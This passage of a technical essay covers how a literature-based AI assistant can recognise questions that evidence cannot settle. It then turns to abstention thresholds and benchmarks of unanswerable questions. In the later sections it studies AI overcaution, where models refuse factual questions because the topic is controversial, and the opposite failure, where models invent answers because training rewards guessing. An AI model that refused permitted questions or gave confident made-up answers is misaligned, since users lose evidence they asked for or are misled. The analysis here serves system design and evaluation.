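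At least four things can prevent any feasible study from settling a question. The question may require a value judgement, the study that would answer it may be too large to run, rival theories may fit all the evidence equally well, or people may be arguing about which concepts to use. A research gap is different, because a study that nobody has run yet could close it.

### Facts and values

The philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complained that writers on morals describe what is the case and then, without warning, start to describe what ought to be. He asked them to explain how an "ought" could follow from premises that contain only "is". The same jump could appear in a draft from the sleep assistant:

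1. People sleep less if someone pays them to.
2. People who sleep less have more car accidents.
3. It is therefore wrong to pay people to sleep less.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Employers pay roofers and deep-sea divers to take risks, and few people think that is wrong. The argument needs another premise, such as "it is wrong to pay people to take this much risk". A check for missing premises could find this one, but a search for evidence about it would return only arguments and opinions.

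Hume also argued, more boldly, that anyone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no fact that makes it vicious until they notice their own disapproval. People who build these systems don't have to accept this, because someone who believes in moral facts can still agree that sleep trials don't measure them.

Hilary Putnam attacked the sharp split between facts and values in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Words such as "cruel" describe and condemn at once, and he argued that nobody can separate the description from the condemnation. He also noted that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is sometimes useful, but he rejected the idea that every statement is either purely factual or purely evaluative, and that value judgements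 can't be reasonable or unreasonable.

His argument creates a practical problem for a literature-based system, because questions that look factual can contain value judgements. "Do these payments exploit poor workers?" depends partly on what workers earn and partly on what counts as exploitation. Even "Does the lost sleep do meaningful harm?" depends on how much harm someone thinks matters. The system can still separate the facts from the value judgement if it states the finding in neutral terms. For example, if it reports two extra accidents a year per 1,000 drivers, the reader can decide whether that is meaningful.

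### Studies too large to run

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask in the language of science but that science can't answer. His first example was the effect of very low doses of radiation on mice.

Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, or roughly 30,000 millirems, double the mutation rate in mice. Regulators had accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirems for the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Weinberg estimated that detecting this increase would take 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

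He doesn't show his working, but his figures fit a standard formula for comparing the number of mutations in two equal groups:

N = 4z² / (p × d²)

Here N is the total number of mice, p is the number of detectable new mutations per unexposed mouse, and d is the relative increase, which is 0.005 in this case. In a one-sided test, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 0.253 for 60%, so 95% confidence requires about 42 times as many mice. Weinberg's two totals differ by a factor of 41, and they imply about one detectable new mutation per 18,500 mice.

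If this reconstruction is right, 8 billion mice are too few. An effect of exactly 0.5% would reach the cut-off only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 18 billion. Under the formula, halving the effect quadruples the number of animals needed, which is why small effects are so hard to study.

Rare events cause the same difficulty. If a reactor has a one in 10 million chance of a catastrophic accident each year, 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would have one such accident on average. Weinberg also considered the behaviour of particular people largely beyond science. Researchers can estimate how many tired drivers will crash, but they can't establish whether a particular tired nurse will crash tonight.

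A user of the sleep assistant might ask whether sleeping ten minutes less each night causes heart disease. Suppose the lost sleep raised the ten-year risk from 10% to 10.1%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that increase would need about 2.8 million people, all keeping to their assigned bedtimes for ten years.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, accepts Weinberg's distinction but objects that he mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer only because of the current state of knowledge. The mouse question seems to be the second kind, so "nobody can know" would be a poor answer to it. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays at low doses rises with the square of the dose, which would make a small dose less harmful than a straight line predicts. He considered this evidence suggestive but not definitive.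 A good response would report it and explain why no direct test exists.

The system can't count on finding a paper that states that a question can't be settled. According to Weinberg, neither side in the dispute over low-dose radiation was quite willing to call the question unresolvable.

### Rival theories that fit the same evidence

That dispute continued for decades. *Using a Thought Experiment to Clarify a Radiobiological Controversy* (Shrader-Frechette, 2001) outlined three major positions on how harm depends on dose. *Epidemiology Without Biology* (Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel, 2016) was still attacking the dominant assumption that radiation does harm at any dose, however low. Curves that agree closely at high doses can differ at low ones. As the dose falls, harm might decrease in a straight line to zero, reach zero at a threshold, or dip below zero because tiny doses do some good. If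 researchers can measure harm precisely only at high doses, their data can't show which curve is right.

Philosophers call this underdetermination. In the radiation case, an experiment could resolve it if someone could afford to run it, but in some cases no observation could decide between the competing hypotheses. Newton believed in absolute space, yet his laws predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest in that space or moving through it at a constant velocity. No experiment could measure that velocity if those laws were exactly right.

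W. V. Quine took Duhem's point that hypotheses are tested together much further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that a person can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs. This is true but doesn't make every question unanswerable. Someone could keep believing that melatonin cures all insomnia by supposing that every failed trial used fake tablets, but that would be unreasonable without some sign that the tablets were fake.

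Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave a more general reply in "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991). New instruments change what scientists can observe, and new background knowledge changes what a theory predicts, so theories that fit the evidence equally well today may not stay tied. A literature-based system should therefore treat most ties as temporary and report which observation would break them. It should call a tie permanent only if it can explain why no observation could break it, as with absolute speed in Newton's physics.

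### Arguments about which concepts to use

Sleep laboratories commonly divided deep sleep into stages 3 and 4 until 2007, when the American Academy of Sleep Medicine merged the two in its scoring rules. A system asked whether stage 4 sleep really exists will find older papers that describe it in detail and newer ones that do not mention it.

*Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap, 1950) distinguishes "internal" questions from "external" ones. People can answer an internal question by following the rules of a system of concepts they have already accepted. Examples are "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" and "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" An external question asks whether the whole system is real, for example whether there are physical objects at all. Carnap thought that external questions have no true or false answer, and that people who argue about them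 are really deciding whether to adopt a way of speaking.

He separated three readings of the question "Are there (really) space-time points?", and the same three apply to stage 4:

- Does this recording contain stage 4 sleep by the old rules? A technician can check.
- Should laboratories keep stage 4 separate from stage 3? This is a decision.
- Does separating them help to predict anything, such as memory or health? Studies can address this, though the answer is a matter of degree.

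Carnap had much bigger systems in mind, such as numbers and physical objects, and Quine argued that the distinction fails for those too. In "On Carnap's Views on Ontology" (1951), he objected that whether a question counts as internal can depend on how someone happens to set up the language. He also denied that anyone can separate statements that are true because of what their words mean from those that are true because of how the world is. Carnap's distinction depends on that separation, and without it, choosing concepts is part of building a scientific theory, and evidence bears on both.

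According to *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird, 2003), philosophers widely regard Carnap's distinction as refuted, largely because of Quine. But in the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), 62.5% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which Quine rejected, and 25.8% were against it.

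The sleep assistant can give a useful answer without taking sides by reporting when the rules changed and whether separate stages predict anything. It would be wrong to tell the user that researchers discovered in 2007 that stage 4 doesn't exist.

### What expert agreement is worth

The survey by Bourget and Chalmers illustrates what a synthesis can report about a philosophical question. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Asked about eating animals in ordinary circumstances, 48.0% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both meat and other animal products is permissible. Another 26.5% allowed only products such as milk, and 18.4% allowed neither.

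A system asked whether eating meat is wrong could give these figures and the response rate, along with the main arguments about animal suffering, human interests and what people can reasonably give up. The user would learn which positions informed people hold and why. Whether that also answers the question depends on whether expert agreement is itself evidence.

There is a serious argument that the majority view among philosophers may deserve some weight. Most people accept medical advice because doctors agree on it, without reading the trials. Philosophers, similarly, have spent years on arguments that a user may never have seen. Bourget and Chalmers describe this argument but don't endorse it for their survey, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

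A calculation shows how much depends on that doubt. On whether moral realism is true (roughly, whether there are objective moral facts), 1,067 philosophers were for and 449 against, a majority of 618. Suppose each had a 51% chance of being right and made up their mind independently. Starting from even odds, the vote would support moral realism by

(0.51 / 0.49)^618

which is about 55 billion to one. If each philosopher had a 49% chance instead, the same vote would count against moral realism by 55 billion to one. Nobody can find out which figure is closer to the truth, because there is no answer key to score philosophers against. Doctors' opinions about treatments are better evidence because trials sometimes prove them wrong.

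The odds are absurdly long in both directions because philosophers don't form their opinions independently. They read the same books and teach one another's students, so 1,516 opinions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

Opinions also depend heavily on how the question describes the case. In the survey, 63.4% thought one ought to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but only 22.0% thought one ought to push a man off a bridge to save the five. If a system found only one of these results and reported it as what philosophers think about sacrificing one person for five, it could give the user the opposite impression to the one they would get from the other result.

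### Could two people still disagree?

A system can look for questions that evidence cannot settle by asking whether two people could accept every relevant finding and still reasonably disagree. "Reasonably" means neither person makes a mistake in logic or dismisses a finding with an excuse they wouldn't accept elsewhere.

The result depends on which findings the two people accept. If they know only what the corpus contains, they could disagree about any research gap. The system should therefore start with the corpus and add findings until the disagreement would end.

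| Both people accept | If that would end the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every finding in the corpus | The corpus can answer the question | Do night-shift workers sleep less than day workers? |
| Every published finding | The question is out of corpus | What is the melting point of gallium? |
| Every finding that a feasible study could add | The question is a research gap | Does melatonin improve sleep after a kidney transplant? (if no trial exists) |
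| Every finding that a study of any size could add | The study is too large to run | Does sleeping ten minutes less cause heart disease? |

If they could still disagree after the last row, the system should identify what they disagree about. For "Is it wrong to pay people to sleep less?", they disagree about a value. For "Does stage 4 sleep really exist?", they disagree about which concepts to use, and for Newton's absolute speed, they disagree about which theory to choose among those that make the same predictions.

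A language model can work through these steps, but it is predicting how an imaginary argument would go. A builder should have people classify a few dozen of the system's real questions and compare their results with the model's.

### Splitting a mixed question

Many users' questions combine a factual part with a value judgement. Weinberg recommends answering everything that science can answer before turning to the rest. His example is a proposed fleet of supersonic passenger jets. Experts agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, so that part was scientific. How the engines' exhaust would affect the ozone layer was less certain, and that question had both scientific and trans-scientific elements. Whether to build the jets was mainly a political choice about costs and values.

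The payment question needs a finer split, because people could object to the payment for several reasons and different evidence bears on each.

| What might make the payment wrong | What evidence could show | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| It harms those who accept it | How much illness the lost sleep causes | How much risk one person may pay another to take |
| It endangers other people | Whether those who accept cause more crashes | How much extra danger strangers should have to bear |
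| People don't understand the risk | Whether they underestimate how tired they are | How well someone must understand a risk to consent to it |
| It takes advantage of poverty | Whether mainly people short of money accept | Whether an offer can be wrong if it leaves a poor person better off |

The system can then give a conditional answer. If the user's main worry is danger to others, the crash studies matter most, but if it is consent, the user needs studies of how well tired people judge their own tiredness. The system still has to run all the earlier checks on the factual parts, because a corpus may contain plenty on short sleep but nothing on payment.

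Evidence can change a person's verdict on a question even when it can't settle the question. If the lost sleep turned out to be harmless, the first two objections in the table would no longer apply, and someone who held only those would have no reason to object. A system that replied only "this is a matter of values" would withhold the findings most likely to change the user's mind.

Questions about research itself can also need splitting. Weinberg classes priorities within science as matters of value, so the literature can answer only part of a question like "What should sleep researchers study next?" Papers can show what is unknown and how many patients it affects, but not whether a common mild complaint matters more than a rare fatal one.

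### Where the test fails

The test is least reliable when a question looks unanswerable only because nobody has found a method. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify chemical elements from their spectra. A system applying the test in 1835 would have classed the question as unanswerable, because the text it learned from described no method for answering it.

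Weinberg's mice may be another case. His total of 8 billion mice depends on how many mutations researchers can detect, which was apparently about one per 18,500 mice. Genome sequencing can now find new mutations directly. If it found 20 in every mouse, a realistic number, the same formula would require about 22,000 mice. The experiment would still be difficult, because a small difference in the fathers' ages or in sequencing errors could produce a gap of 0.5 per cent on its own. But a builder who had hard-coded low-dose radiation as an unanswerable topic would now be too pessimistic.

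The system should therefore state the obstacle and the date of its judgement, as it does when a search finds nothing. Readers can see what would have to change if it writes "A trial would need about 2.8 million people", but not if it writes "Science cannot answer this", which will sound just as authoritative after someone has found a way to answer the question.

The test misclassifies some value questions because no reasonable person disagrees about the answer. For example, it would class "Is it wrong to keep prisoners awake for entertainment?" as answerable from the findings, although no sleep study supplies the moral premise. This error does little harm if the system simply answers yes, but the system shouldn't cite a paper on sleep deprivation as proof.

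Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. Two people might disagree about whether naps are good for you because one means a 20-minute nap and the other a three-hour one. The system should establish what the question means before it runs the test. Forecasts also need separate treatment. Two people who accept every current finding can disagree about whether a new sleeping pill will reach the market by 2030, but they will know the answer in 2030.

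The word "reasonably" is the hardest to apply. If the system interprets it too loosely, every factual question will appear unanswerable, because Quine's point then allows anyone to keep any belief. A system that interprets it too strictly will treat the majority's values as the only reasonable ones. It helps to ask the model to write out the best case for each side, because a reviewer can then see whether one side depends on rejecting a finding.

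### How well models recognise these questions

Research on this began with collections of questions that have no definite answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced one called SelfAware. Its developers gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 (36%) that all three analysts judged unanswerable. The low share suggests that people often disagree about whether a question has an answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* describes the set as containing subjective questions, philosophical questions and questions without a scientific consensus. A better study might settle some of the questions that lack a consensus.

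*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger collection, Known-Unknown Questions. Paid workers wrote 3,437 questions that nobody could answer and gave a reason for each. The researchers sorted these into six categories, including unsolved problems (437 questions) and "controversial" questions (676), such as "How do you describe happiness?" They also added 3,447 ordinary questions on similar subjects.

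GPT-4 did best among the models that the researchers hadn't trained on the task, with an F1 score of 0.762. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, it missed about a quarter of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the others. Training on the collection raised the F1 score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, though the trained models answered slightly fewer of the ordinary questions correctly.

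These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't measure the skill that a literature-based system needs. Software checked whether each response resembled stock phrases expressing uncertainty, so a model could earn full marks by giving the same vague reply to "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" and "How do you describe happiness?" A good answer to the first would be a forecast with a probability, while a good answer to the second would explain what different people mean by happiness.

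Later tests still divide questions into answerable and unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes subjective questions among its 20 datasets. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses that benchmark to test a model trained to reply "I don't know" in a fixed form. Of the 8,220 prompts, 3,678 are unanswerable, and these include moral dilemmas alongside unknown facts, false premises and outdated information. Software detects abstentions by looking for the exact phrase, so it would count a bare "I don't know" but not a response that split the payment question and explained the remaining value judgement. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can tell a value question from a missing fact.

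A prompt in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) is closer to what a builder needs. With this prompt, a model first names the core issue in a question and its answer, normally in no more than 15 words, and then classifies how widely the issue applies and what kind of issue it is. A builder would have to replace the categories, which are meant for judging whether an answer's values are appropriate. Naming the issue first is worth copying, because a reviewer can check from the log whether the model correctly identified what people disagree about.

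Results for real search products are less encouraging. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested public AI systems that search the web and write cited answers, partly on debate questions. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a long report, gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the debate questions. Perplexity's ordinary search product did so for more than 83%, nearly always in a very confident tone. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" wording of the same debate.

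If a debate depends on a fact and the evidence strongly favours one side, a one-sided answer isn't a mistake, and a balanced one would mislead. Paired wordings that produce answers favouring opposite sides are better evidence of a problem than a single one-sided answer, because a change of wording shouldn't reverse a conclusion that comes from the papers. A builder can run the same check by asking "Why is it wrong to pay people to sleep less?" and "Why is it acceptable to pay people to sleep less?"

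### Counting papers and avoiding controversy

A system that doesn't recognise a value question may answer it by counting papers. Suppose the sleep corpus contains 30 papers that discuss paying people to stay awake, and 24 of them call it unethical. The system might write that the literature shows such payments are wrong. But people who object to a practice are probably more likely to write about it than people who don't object, and one author may have written ten of the 24. Sleep researchers may also value sleep more than most people do. In a corpus of economics papers, the majority might consider the payments acceptable.

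Counting studies misleads on factual questions too, as the 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs showed, but a reader can combine factual results into a better estimate. There is no equivalent calculation for moral opinions. The system should report the reasons the papers give, and mention the count only to describe who holds which view. A reviewer can find this mistake in the logs by searching for answers that contain "wrong", "should" or "acceptable" and whose only support is a phrase such as "most studies conclude".

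The opposite mistake is to refuse a factual question because people argue about its subject. Suppose a user asks whether spring clock changes cause heart attacks. Politicians disagree about whether to abolish clock changes, but hospital records can show whether heart attacks rise in the following days. Replying only that the subject is controversial would withhold evidence the user asked for. Amayuelas and colleagues may have made this mistake more likely by labelling subjective questions "controversial", because a model trained on that label could learn to react to heated subjects rather than to a lack of evidence.

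A builder can test for both mistakes by varying the kind of question and the amount of controversy separately.

| | Little controversy | Much controversy |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | Does caffeine delay sleep? | Do spring clock changes cause heart attacks? |
| **Value** | Is it wrong to keep prisoners awake for entertainment? | Is it wrong to pay people to sleep less? |

A system that reacts to controversy will hedge on both questions in the right-hand column or refuse both. It should answer the question about clock changes from the evidence, including any real disagreement between studies, and split the question about payment into the part that evidence can answer and the part that it can't. If the log shows that the system declined the clock question without running a search, it declined because of the subject rather than the evidence.

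## Setting when to decline, what to say and how to test it

A system makes a mistake whether it refuses the clock-change question or invents an answer to it. Inventing an answer usually does more harm than refusing, and the greater the difference, the more confident a system should be before it answers.

### When to answer

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the user and a wrong answer costs e. Declining costs d, because the user then has to look elsewhere or act without evidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth pb − (1 − p)e on average, while declining is worth −d. Answering is the better choice when

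p > (e − d) / (b + e)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining loses 0.5, the threshold is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, so the system should answer only if it has more than a 70% chance of being right. Other situations call for very different thresholds. The penalties in the table are invented, and a right answer earns 1 point in every row.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of declining | Threshold |
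|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who will check the sources | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The main example | 4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| A night nurse with nobody else to ask | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| A question about a drug dose | 20 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| An exam that only counts right answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can measure these values exactly, but to set the threshold a builder needs only k, the number of right answers users would give up to avoid one wrong answer. Withholding a wrong answer gains e − d and withholding a right one loses b + d, so k is (e − d) / (b + d) and the threshold is k / (k + 1). In the main example, k is about 2.3. A builder can ask users for k directly, and ask separately for topics such as doses.

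The rule works only if p is accurate. If a generator assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right but only 60% are, they will pass a threshold of 0.7 when they should fail. The builder can check p by testing the system on questions with known answers and grouping its answers by p. About 70% of the answers with p near 0.7 should be right. If the measured rate differs, the builder should use it in place of p for that group.

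The penalties for wrong answers and for declining can also change which policy is better. If GPT-4o had declined the 280 HotPotQA questions for which it had insufficient context, it would have lost 167 right answers and avoided at most 113 wrong ones. But under the penalties in the main example, answering them all could score as low as 167 − 4 × 113 = −285, while declining them all would score −140.

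### Accuracy against answer rate

A builder can see the effect of every threshold at once by sorting test questions by the system's confidence in its answers, from highest to lowest. If the system answers only the first few, its answer rate is low and its accuracy should be high. Answering each further question raises the answer rate and tends to lower the accuracy. Plotting accuracy against answer rate gives a curve on which each point corresponds to a threshold the builder could choose.

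The table gives four points on such a curve, with invented results for 1,000 questions. The score uses the costs in the main example.

| Lowest estimated chance answered | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 95.0% | 380 | 20 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 90.0% | 540 | 60 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 82.5% | 660 | 140 | 200 | 0 |
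| 0.30 | 100% | 72.0% | 720 | 280 | 0 | −400 |

The second row scores best, as the rule predicts, because the system answers the questions it has an 80% chance of getting right and declines those with a 60% chance. The threshold applies to each question separately, not to overall accuracy. A system that kept answering as long as its overall accuracy stayed above 70% would answer everything, with 72% accuracy, and get the worst score of the four. A large number of easy questions can keep the average high despite the bad answers.

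The curve also shows whether the confidence estimates are useful. If it is flat, declining more often makes the system less helpful without making it more accurate. The pipeline by Abdaljalil and colleagues had this problem on PubMedQA, where all six models made slightly more errors per answer when they answered fewer questions.

### Five checks in a row

A system that checks a question's topic, retrieved context, presuppositions, assumptions and values has five chances to reject a good question. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good questions, and their errors are independent, the system will wrongly reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of them. To keep the total at 5%, each check could wrongly reject only about 1%.

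Real errors aren't independent. The total would stay at 5% if all five checks failed on the same questions, and reach 25% if no two failed on the same question. Finding the actual total requires running the whole system on questions that the corpus answers.

A check should be judged by the answers that it alone stops. In the main example, stopping a wrong answer gains 3.5 and stopping a right one loses 1.5, so a check is worth keeping if more than 30% of those answers would have been wrong. To measure this, the builder has to run every check during testing, even when an earlier one would have stopped the answer, and generate the answer anyway.

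Most of these checks don't need to block an answer. If the system can't confirm a presupposition, it can add a clause saying so, and a false alarm then takes a few seconds of the reader's time instead of depriving them of the answer. The context label and the generator's confidence can be combined into a single estimate of p, as in the regression by Joren and colleagues, so that one doubtful signal can't block an answer by itself. A check for dangerous requests should still be able to do so.

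### What each response should contain

Each verdict calls for a different response.

| Verdict | What the response must contain | Whether to give a partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the corpus | What the collection covers, and that the question falls outside it | Only from the generator's memory, labelled as such and without citations |
| Near, but no answer found | Which sources the system searched and when; the closest studies and how each differs from the question | Yes, if the closest studies are useful and the response draws no conclusion from them about the original question |
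| Research gap | A paper that describes the gap, its date, and the result of a search for later studies | Yes, along with the kind of study that would answer the question |
| False presupposition | The correction first, with the passage that supports it | Yes, to the corrected question, but no instructions that rely on the false belief |
| Unsupported presupposition | That the search could not confirm it, if it is doubtful and the answer depends on it | Yes, on the stated condition that it is true |
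| Answer depends on an assumption | The finding as the study reported it, and the assumption that would change the conclusion if it were false | Yes, with the conclusion weakened to match |
| Value question | The relevant findings, and the value that people disagree about | Yes, to the factual parts, with what follows from each of the main values |

For the transplant question, the sleep assistant could write: "I searched 20,000 sleep papers on 7 October 2026 and found no study of melatonin after a kidney transplant. One trial found that melatonin helped patients on dialysis. Transplant recipients take different drugs, so that result may not apply to them."

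When several verdicts apply to one question, the system should give any warning about danger first, then any correction, then the missing evidence, so that a reader who stops early still sees the most important part. Software failures need their own message. If the system couldn't open a paper, it should report that instead of reporting that the paper contains no answer.

A refusal can also be right for the wrong reason, so a test should grade the explanation too. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this, which makes it a better pattern for grading the responses in the table than a count of refusals. Its comparison with older tests leaves the explanation scores blank because those tests supply no reference explanations to grade against.

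### When a partial answer is better than none

The values from the main example can also show whether a partial answer is worthwhile. Suppose a plain "yes" to the transplant question has a 55% chance of being right. Its expected value is 0.55 − 0.45 × 4 = −1.25, so declining, at −0.5, is better. Now suppose the response about dialysis patients has a 95% chance of being accurate and is worth 0.3 to the user if it is. Its expected value is 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.085, which is better than either declining or answering "yes".

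Readers may mistake the partial answer for a "yes". Those who do are no better off than if the system had written "yes", so the partial answer is better than declining only if fewer than about 44% of readers make this mistake. A builder can test for this by showing the response to a few dozen users and asking what they took it to mean.

Partial answers become a bad choice when the penalty for errors is very high. If the penalty were 20 instead of 4, the same response would be worth −0.715, and the system should decline and refer the user to a pharmacist.

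### Generating a test from any corpus

A test has to fit the corpus, because a question that one collection can't answer may be easy for another. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe UAEval4RAG, a tool that writes unanswerable requests for any corpus. (They are a different team from the one behind *ELOQ*.) It covers six categories, shown here with examples for the sleep assistant:

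- **Underspecified:** "Is this dose safe?", with no drug or dose named.
- **False presupposition:** "Which trial proved that melatonin cures sleep apnoea?", if no trial did.
- **Nonsensical:** "How many litres are there in a nap?"
- **Modality-limited:** a request for a brain scan from a system that handles only text.
- **Safety-concerned:** "How can I put my flatmate to sleep without his knowing?"
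- **Out-of-database:** a question on a related subject that the corpus doesn't answer.

For the first five categories, the software picks a random passage, and a language model writes a request in the chosen category and explains why it fits. A second prompt checks the result. For out-of-database requests, the software extracts key phrases from the corpus, collects recent news articles about them and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then retrieves passages from the corpus and keeps the question only if a model finds no answer in them. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 requests for each of two corpora and judged that 92% matched their category.

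In the last step, the software will wrongly label a question unanswerable if the retriever misses a passage that answers it. A system that uses the same retriever will miss the same passage and earn credit for declining. The builder should therefore check the labels with a different kind of search.

The six categories leave out research gaps and value questions, so a builder has to add them. Harmful requests belong in a separate test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes declining these requests from declining for lack of knowledge because the model is doing something different in each case.

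### What the scores reward

UAEval4RAG's main measure is the acceptable ratio, the share of responses to unanswerable requests that meet the criteria for their category. For an underspecified request, the system may refuse, ask for clarification or give a balanced answer that covers several readings. For a request for an image, only a statement that it can't supply one counts. The joint score combines this ratio with the share of answerable questions that the system gets right:

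joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

Peng and colleagues let the user choose the weights, but no choice fixes the score's main flaw, that it counts both a false refusal and a wrong answer as "not correct". Suppose two systems each get 80% of answerable questions right, but one declines the rest and the other gets them wrong. They have the same correctness, yet with the penalties in the main example, the first is worth 0.7 per question and the second is worth 0.

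The researchers' comparison of three prompts shows why a builder also needs the answer rate. They ran a GPT-4 model with each prompt on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions. The accuracy when answering and the joint score in this table can be calculated from the other columns.

| Prompt | Answerable questions answered | Answerable questions right | Accuracy when answering | Acceptable ratio | Joint score |
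|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 62% | 61.7% | 52.8% |
| Second | 59.0% | 44.0% | 75% | 85.8% | 56.5% |
| Third | 25.0% | 16.0% | 64% | 88.0% | 37.6% |

The second prompt made the system more selective. Right answers fell by five points, while wrong answers fell by about half. The third prompt mostly made the system refuse. Compared with the second, it improved results on unanswerable requests by about two points, but it reduced right answers by 28 points and made the system less accurate when it did answer.

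The overall acceptable ratio can also mislead, because the test contains equal numbers of requests from each category. On one corpus, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of out-of-database requests but only 17% of underspecified ones, and its overall ratio was 52.5%. A builder whose users rarely ask vague questions should look at each category separately.

### Questions that need several steps

Out-of-database requests were among the easiest in UAEval4RAG, perhaps because each one comes from a single article. Real questions often combine something the corpus contains with something it lacks. For example, a user might ask whether a sleeping pill approved last month works better than an older one. If the corpus has trials of only the older drug, the system can retrieve good evidence about that drug and invent the rest of the comparison.

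*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates questions of this kind, called CRUMQs. The software collects recent news and research articles on the corpus's topics and cuts them into passages. It groups two to six passages, at least one from outside the corpus, and a language model writes questions that require combining them. A question is fully unanswerable if all its passages come from outside the corpus, and partially unanswerable if only some do. The software then discards questions that can be answered from the ten nearest corpus passages, or that don't need the intended number of steps.

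The researchers made 3,048 questions from two large document collections and tested systems that used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The acceptable ratio was between 0.23 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 to 0.67 on UAEval4RAG's out-of-database requests for the same collections. The ratio fell further as the number of steps rose. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between the two tests is more informative now than the scores.

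The team also found that shortcuts, such as matching a name in one passage without connecting it to the others, accounted for up to 96.7% of a model's score on an older multi-step test and at most 23.6% on CRUMQs. A system can therefore do well on the older test without combining evidence.

Some of the "unanswerable" labels are still doubtful, because the three systems gave the expected answer to 12% to 19% of these questions and 26% to 39% of the UAEval4RAG requests. Either the corpus contained those answers or the models supplied them from memory. Answers from memory will become more common as new models train on the articles behind the questions, so a builder should create new questions whenever the generator changes.

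### Why reasoning training can make models decline less

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled AbstentionBench from existing and adapted datasets to test language models without giving them a corpus. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups: unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. The team tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to almost zero on a set of medical questions, and larger Llama models did little better than small ones.

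The most surprising result was that models abstained less after extra training to reason step by step. The researchers compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even on maths and science questions, the main subjects of the extra training. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting the information needed to solve an ordinary problem, and the reasoning models often invented the missing details. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

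The way training scores answers may be a cause. If a model gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, the decision rule gives a threshold of zero, as in the last row of the table of costs, so guessing is never worse than declining. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect that the training reward favours definite answers.

Similarly, the more recent *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions on answerable and unanswerable questions of similar difficulty. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering. The largest models had 32 billion parameters,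 so the study doesn't cover the leading commercial systems. However, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 also declined unsuitable instructions for robots less often at higher reasoning settings.

The damage seems to come from the reward rather than reasoning itself. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small models with a different reward, which penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether essential information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. These studies tested models without a retriever, so a builder should test a literature-based system at several reasoning settings before choosing one.

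### Signs of doubt that don't reach the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer. To look for the cause, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that lacked a necessary condition or had some other flaw. Most of the models declined fewer than half of these problems.

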